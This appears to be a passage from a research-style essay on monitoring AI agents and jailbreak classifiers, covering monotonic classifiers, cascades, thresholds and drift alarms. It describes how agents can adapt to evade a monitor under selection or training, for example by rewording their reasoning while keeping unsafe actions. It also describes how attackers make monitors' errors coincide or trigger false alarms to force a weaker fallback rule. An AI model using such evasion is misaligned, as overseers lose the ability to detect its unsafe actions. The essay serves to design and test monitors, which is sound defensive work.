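Incer and colleagues also tested each classifier on later scans without retraining it, to see how it handled drift, and the ordinary classifier had higher informedness than the monotonic one in all ten tests. With training data from before March 2013, for instance, informedness fell from 0.67 to 0.43 for the ordinary classifier by June 2014, and from 0.56 to 0.40 for the monotonic one. Malware authors were presumably adapting to commercial antivirus products during this time, but nobody was targeting these two classifiers. An operator who expected only drift would have done better with the ordinary classifier.

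The monotonic classifier combines 1,000 decision trees and about 100,000 features, so it is not simple in the sense of having few weights. It ignores only the evidence that an attacker could easily supply. A short count of warning signs is also monotonic, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can easily remove those signs.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to logs of what a program does while running, which resemble an agent's record of actions. Each new line can raise but never lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so harmless activity can't dilute a warning sign the way it did for the averaging probes on long prompts. But false alarms still add up over long, safe sessions, so the monitor may need a higher threshold for agents that work for hours.

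### Adaptation without intent

An AI agent's behaviour can adapt to a monitor even if the agent doesn't know about it. A developer may compare several versions of an agent and release the one with the fewest flags. Leaving aside false flags, a version can have a low flag rate because it rarely does anything unsafe or because the monitor misses most of its unsafe actions. Choosing the version with the fewest flags can therefore favour one whose unsafe actions the monitor misses.

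| | Unsafe actions | Share caught | Flagged actions | Unsafe actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Version B | 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Version B gets 14 times as many unsafe actions past the monitor, although neither version was trying to avoid it. Training can have the same effect in many small steps. If the developer penalises the agent whenever the monitor flags it, training reinforces any change that reduces flags. When a cue is easy to change, the agent may learn to change it and keep the unsafe behaviour. The developer may then see the flag rate fall and conclude that the agent has become safer.

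The German banks may be a human example of this. Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimates for existing borrowers when their loans moved to the new rules, but the understatement was worse for loans made after the reform. They conclude that the new incentives made the models themselves less accurate, without anyone explicitly lowering old estimates. This doesn't rule out intent, and they still think the most natural interpretation is that banks took advantage of their discretion.

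The easiest cue for an agent to change is usually its own description of what it is doing, which is another reason to hide that text from a judge. Private reasoning is a harder case. It helped METR's monitors, but if a developer penalises reasoning that looks suspicious, the agent can learn to write something else and still take the same action. Changing the reasoning hinders the agent only when it needs to write out its plan in order to act on it, which is more likely on hard tasks. A developer who wants to keep this evidence should therefore avoid using the reasoning as a training target.

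A developer can check for adaptation much as Behn and colleagues did, by comparing a measure that has consequences with a similar one that does not. The developer needs a second monitor that relies on different cues and is not used in training or in choosing between versions of the agent. If the first monitor's flags fall sharply while the second still flags as many unsafe actions as before, the agent has probably adapted to the first. The second monitor stops being a useful check if the developer starts rejecting versions because of its flags, since that is also a form of selection.

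## Combining a simple monitor with a complex one

An operator with both a simple monitor and a complex one can combine them. The system can require both monitors to flag an action before it counts as flagged, flag it if either one does, or let the simple monitor decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to the complex monitor.

### Three ways to combine two monitors

In an invented example, the simple monitor misses 20% of unsafe actions and flags 5% of safe ones, while the complex monitor misses 10% and flags 2%. If their errors are independent, both monitors miss the same 2% of unsafe actions and flag the same 0.1% of safe ones. If the simple monitor also makes four fifths of the complex monitor's errors, these figures rise to 8% and 1.6%.

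Suppose the simple monitor passes its uncertain cases to the complex one, and that these cases include 36% of unsafe actions, 9.5% of safe ones, and most of the simple monitor's errors. The simple monitor still confidently clears 4% of unsafe actions and confidently flags 0.5% of safe ones, and the complex monitor can't correct those errors because it never receives them. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the complex monitor misses a tenth of the 36%, so the cascade misses 4% + 3.6% = 7.6% of unsafe actions. The table's figures for errors that mostly coincide assume that the shared errors are spread evenly over the simple monitor's errors.

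| Arrangement | Independent errors: missed | Safe flagged | Informedness | Coinciding errors: missed | Safe flagged | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple monitor alone | 20% | 5% | 0.75 | 20% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Complex monitor alone | 10% | 2% | 0.88 | 10% | 2% | 0.88 |
| Flag only if both flag | 28% | 0.1% | 0.72 | 22% | 1.6% | 0.76 |
| Flag if either flags | 2% | 6.9% | 0.91 | 8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
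| Pass on uncertain cases | 7.6% | 0.7% | 0.92 | 10.9% | 2.0% | 0.87 |

When the two monitors' errors are independent, the cascade has the highest informedness, and the complex monitor assesses less than a tenth of ordinary traffic. When their errors mostly coincide, the cascade does slightly worse than the complex monitor alone, so its only advantage is that the complex monitor assesses less traffic.

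The best arrangement also depends on how bad a miss is. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and with independent errors, requiring both monitors to flag an action has the lowest expected loss if a miss is about 14 to 290 times as bad as a false flag. The cascade is best from about 290 to 11,000 times, and flagging an action when either monitor does is best above that. Claude Code's auto mode requires both of its stages to flag an action, and the same calculation favours including the second stage unless a miss is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false flag. A false flag in auto mode usually causes one retry, so a serious leak could well be more than 7,800 times as bad.

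Simple and complex monitors can make quite different errors. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained both a support vector machine on word and character counts and a small neural language model, Mamba-130M, to detect jailbreaks. On new prompts from familiar sources, only 23% of the two models' errors overlapped. When the researchers disguised the prompts by replacing letters with digits and adding invisible characters, the best count-based classifier beat a fine-tuned Gemma 2B by more than 26 points of F1.

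An attacker can make the monitors' errors coincide. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, collected 49 attack prompts that a DeBERTa-based classifier scored as safe after an automated search optimised them against it. Comparing its scores with those of one other classifier exposed up to 46 of them. A second comparison raised the total to 48, and a third added none. Each comparison also adds false alarms, and Leong did not adjust the thresholds for this. In another experiment, the attacker optimised prompts against two closely related classifiers at once. Both had originally scored 13 of the prompts as unsafe, and the attacker got 6 of those 13 past both.

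### The Gemini cascade

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported results for a cascade of their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It clears a prompt if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is at or above an upper one, and otherwise uses Flash's verdict. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than the probe (2.6%) or Flash (2.0%) alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. (An appendix puts the share of prompts sent to Flash at about 3%.)

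Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would have left the error at about 2.6%. To get below 2.0%, Flash had to remove at least 23% of the probe's weighted error while assessing only 8% of the prompts, so the probe's scores must have indicated fairly well which of its verdicts were wrong.

The researchers find the thresholds by first sending every prompt to Flash. They then move prompts to the probe from either end of the score range, always choosing the end that adds less error per Flash call avoided. Some of these steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong. For the same reason, sending too many prompts to Flash increases the cascade's error.

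The evidence that the cascade beats Flash is weak, because most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Much of the uncertainty comes from the probe, whose test error depends on which random starting point the researchers selected. They also plotted test error at many thresholds, so the lowest point probably slightly understates the error, though they consider this harmless. The cost saving is much more certain.

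Other cascades have saved computation without outperforming the better of their monitors. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a cascade that pairs a small text classifier with an 8-billion-parameter guard model. Its F1 was 77.4 when it sent 43% of prompts to the larger model and 81.1 when it sent 62%. Its results fell between those of the two models used alone.

If the Gemini result holds, it supports combining information over ignoring it. A system that sends every prompt to Flash discards the probe's score, even where the probe is more reliable. But the cascade also ignores a lot, much like a fast-and-frugal tree. For about 92% of prompts, it uses only a single score from a probe that discards all but the highest-scoring windows of the text. Sending those prompts to Flash too would add information, but the system would then need a good way to weigh Flash's output against the probe's score.

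### Confident errors

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for passing on a case. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first model is right about the case, *p*₂ the probability that the second is right, and *c* the cost of using the second. The cascade should pass on the case when

*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*.

Most cascades use only the first model's confidence, which is an estimate of *p*₁. This works if the second model is equally reliable on every case. It can fail if the second model is good at only some kinds of cases, if the labels are noisy, or if the distribution shifts. Tests on images also tried a small network trained to predict when the second model would outperform the first. This worked better than confidence under distribution shift, but such a network could also overfit.

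When inputs differ from the training data, the first monitor may be confidently wrong and never pass the case to the second. Majhi and colleagues found this with GuardChain, a cascade of text patterns, a count-based classifier and Mamba. The count-based stage settled 80% of prompts from familiar sources at close to the best accuracy. But on five sources held out of training, it classified 72% of attacks as harmless with high confidence, so later stages could catch at most 28% of them.

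The classifier gives almost no weight to words that were not in its training data, so it finds no warning signs in an attack with unfamiliar wording. Sending 20% of the prompts from new sources to Mamba, presumably with looser thresholds, raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. Because 97% of these prompts were attacks, an F1 of 0.573 means the cascade still caught only about 40% of the attacks.

Confidence can stay high even when a classifier does no better than chance. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a logistic classifier on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) and then added artificial drift to the embeddings. AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. The drift moved many scores to the wrong side of the threshold but left them far from it.

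The paper describes the drift as about one degree, but its formula for random drift adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, which turns an embedding by about 31 degrees. It also notes that real model updates may behave differently. The result shows that confidence is a poor warning of failure, but it is weak evidence that small updates cause such failures.

The second monitor can fail silently too. Leong gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, a limit of 16 tokens per verdict and got no valid score from any of them on 100 prompts, because they had used up the limit on hidden reasoning. A cascade that treats an empty reply as "safe" would then clear every case it sent to the second monitor.

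New kinds of request also make it harder to choose between models. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied routers, which pick one of several models to answer a request. When they held out whole categories of request, the router rarely chose a different model from the single one picked on the training data. They also found that using the test labels to pick the best single model gave it an unfair advantage, which was much larger on new categories than on a random split. For the same reason, a tester should compare a cascade of monitors with the best single monitor chosen without the test labels.

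### Thresholds when the base rate changes

When only the base rate changes, an operator can calculate how far to move the threshold. Suppose a monitor's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one, centred on 0 for safe actions and 3 for unsafe ones. Its AUROC is then 0.98 at any base rate. If the base rate is *b* and a miss is *L* times as bad as a false flag, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is

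*t* = 3/2 + (1/3) ln[(1 − *b*)/(*bL*)].

The table uses *L* = 1,000.

| Base rate | Best threshold | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.73 | 1.2% | 23.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.27 | 23.2% | 1.2% |

If the base rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and the operator keeps the old threshold, the expected loss is almost seven times as high as with the best threshold for the new rate. When unsafe actions are rare, a tenfold drop in the base rate changes the best threshold by nearly as much as a tenfold drop in the harm of a miss.

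Kramár and colleagues tested a change of this kind by giving misses a fifth of their original weight and choosing new thresholds. The selected probe, which originally had a higher error than Flash, then had a lower one (0.88% against 1.32%). It flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed more attacks. Flash returned only a verdict, so it had no threshold to adjust. Rewording its instructions in eight ways sometimes reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, but no version reduced both.

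An operator could try to estimate the new base rate from the share of actions that the monitor flags. With miss rate *m* and false-positive rate *f*,

*b* = (share flagged − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*).

This works badly when unsafe actions are rare. At a true base rate of 1 in 10,000, an error of 0.01 percentage points in *f* is as large as the base rate.

### Detecting a shift from a monitor's scores

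Leong tested whether an operator could detect a shift without any labels, by comparing a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the difference. For every possible score *s*, it takes the share of recent scores at or below *s* and the share of earlier scores at or below *s*, and finds the largest gap:

*D* = maxₛ |*F*recent(*s*) − *F*earlier(*s*)|.

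An alarm sounds when *D* exceeds a threshold. To set it, Leong ran 50 simulated streams without a shift, recorded the highest *D* in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values.

Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new source. The 800 runs covered four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. In 87% of the runs, the alarm came after the shift and a matched stream without a shift triggered no alarm. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 40 prompts after the shift. The remaining runs had false alarms, but no shift went undetected.

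If every new prompt scored higher than all the earlier ones, *D* would equal the share of new prompts in the window. With the window of 100 and threshold of 0.29 that Leong used in one test, the alarm would then come after about 30 new prompts. The DeBERTa classifier came close to this, taking 24 to 37 prompts on average. Llama Guard took 28 prompts to detect attacks with optimised suffixes, but 94 to detect harmful requests in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore.

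These shifts were easy to detect because the streams went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. In a simulation with a smaller change, the test detected the shift 80% of the time only when at least 20% of new prompts came from the shifted source. A method that adds up small deviations detected a share of 4%, but only after about 930 prompts. If the base rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a window of 100 prompts would contain 0.1 unsafe prompts on average, far too few for the test to detect the change.

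Harmless changes can also set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong mixed in other harmless material, such as creative writing and code, and fell to 2.6% after recalibration on the mixed traffic. The test also missed attacks that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier in 38 of 40 runs, because the classifier gave most of them the same low scores as harmless prompts. Score alarms, like cascades, are therefore vulnerable when the classifier is confidently wrong.

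After an alarm, Leong's system tries to correct the classifier's certainty. It lists the labels it can't rule out for each prompt and abstains unless exactly one remains. The share of lists that include the true label is called coverage, and the target is 90%. To adapt to the shift, the system gives more weight to old labelled prompts that resemble the new ones.

This correction failed for three of the four classifiers. The embeddings have so many dimensions that a logistic regression could separate the old prompts from the new ones perfectly, so every old prompt received the same minimum weight. For paraphrased harmful prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and the correction restored only 1.5 percentage points. For the DeBERTa classifier, however, it raised coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%.

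Discarding information helped the correction. When Leong compressed the embeddings to 32 numbers, coverage on a set of public jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, another guard model. With 128 numbers, the correction failed again for both. Leong measured this improvement on only one kind of shift. The old labelled prompts were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, so it is unclear how well the correction would work on ordinary traffic.

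### When an alarm could justify a fixed rule

An operator could respond to an alarm by replacing the learned classifier with a fixed rule. This makes sense if the classifier has become worse than the rule and the alarm is reliable enough. Let *G* be the informedness lost by switching when nothing has changed, and *H* the informedness gained by switching after a real shift. If *q* is the probability that an alarm reflects such a shift, switching raises expected informedness when

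*q* > *G*/(*G* + *H*).

Suppose the classifier's informedness is 0.85 before a shift and 0.45 after it, while the rule's is 0.60 in both cases. Then *G* is 0.25 and *H* is 0.15, so *q* must exceed 0.625. If a harmful shift occurs in 5% of monitoring periods and the alarm detects 90% of them, *q* depends on the false-alarm rate as follows.

| False-alarm rate per period | Chance that an alarm is right |
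|---|---|
| 2% (Leong's best classifier) | 70% |
| 5.6% (average of the four) | 46% |
| 23.4% (mixed traffic, not recalibrated) | 17% |

Only the first would justify switching, and a shift in 5% of periods is a generous assumption. Leong measured false alarms over streams of 500 prompts. A service with a million prompts a day handles 2,000 such streams, so a 2% rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day. If a harmful shift occurred in only one stream in a thousand, about 4% of alarms would come from a real one.

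The rule must also keep working after the shift, and the hand-written rules in *AgentTrust* did not. A rule is a more plausible fallback if it checks facts the shift doesn't affect, such as whether a command can delete data. An attacker who knew about the fallback could also trigger alarms on purpose, so that the system switches to a rule that is easier to evade.

Apparently no one has published a test of an alarm that switches a monitor to a fixed rule. Leong did not test one and recommends investigating alarms rather than enforcing anything automatically. The closest evidence is Bhatti and Vaddina's offline calculation for a system that switches to a fallback model depending on whether the first model notices planted instructions. The same attack raised or lowered the estimated harm depending on the fallback model.

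With a cascade, the operator can respond to an alarm by widening the range of scores that count as uncertain. A false alarm then mainly adds calls to the complex monitor, so the alarm can be much less reliable and still be useful. But the operator would have to widen the range a lot to catch attacks that the first monitor scores as clearly safe, and may have to send all traffic to the second monitor until someone has labelled enough new cases.
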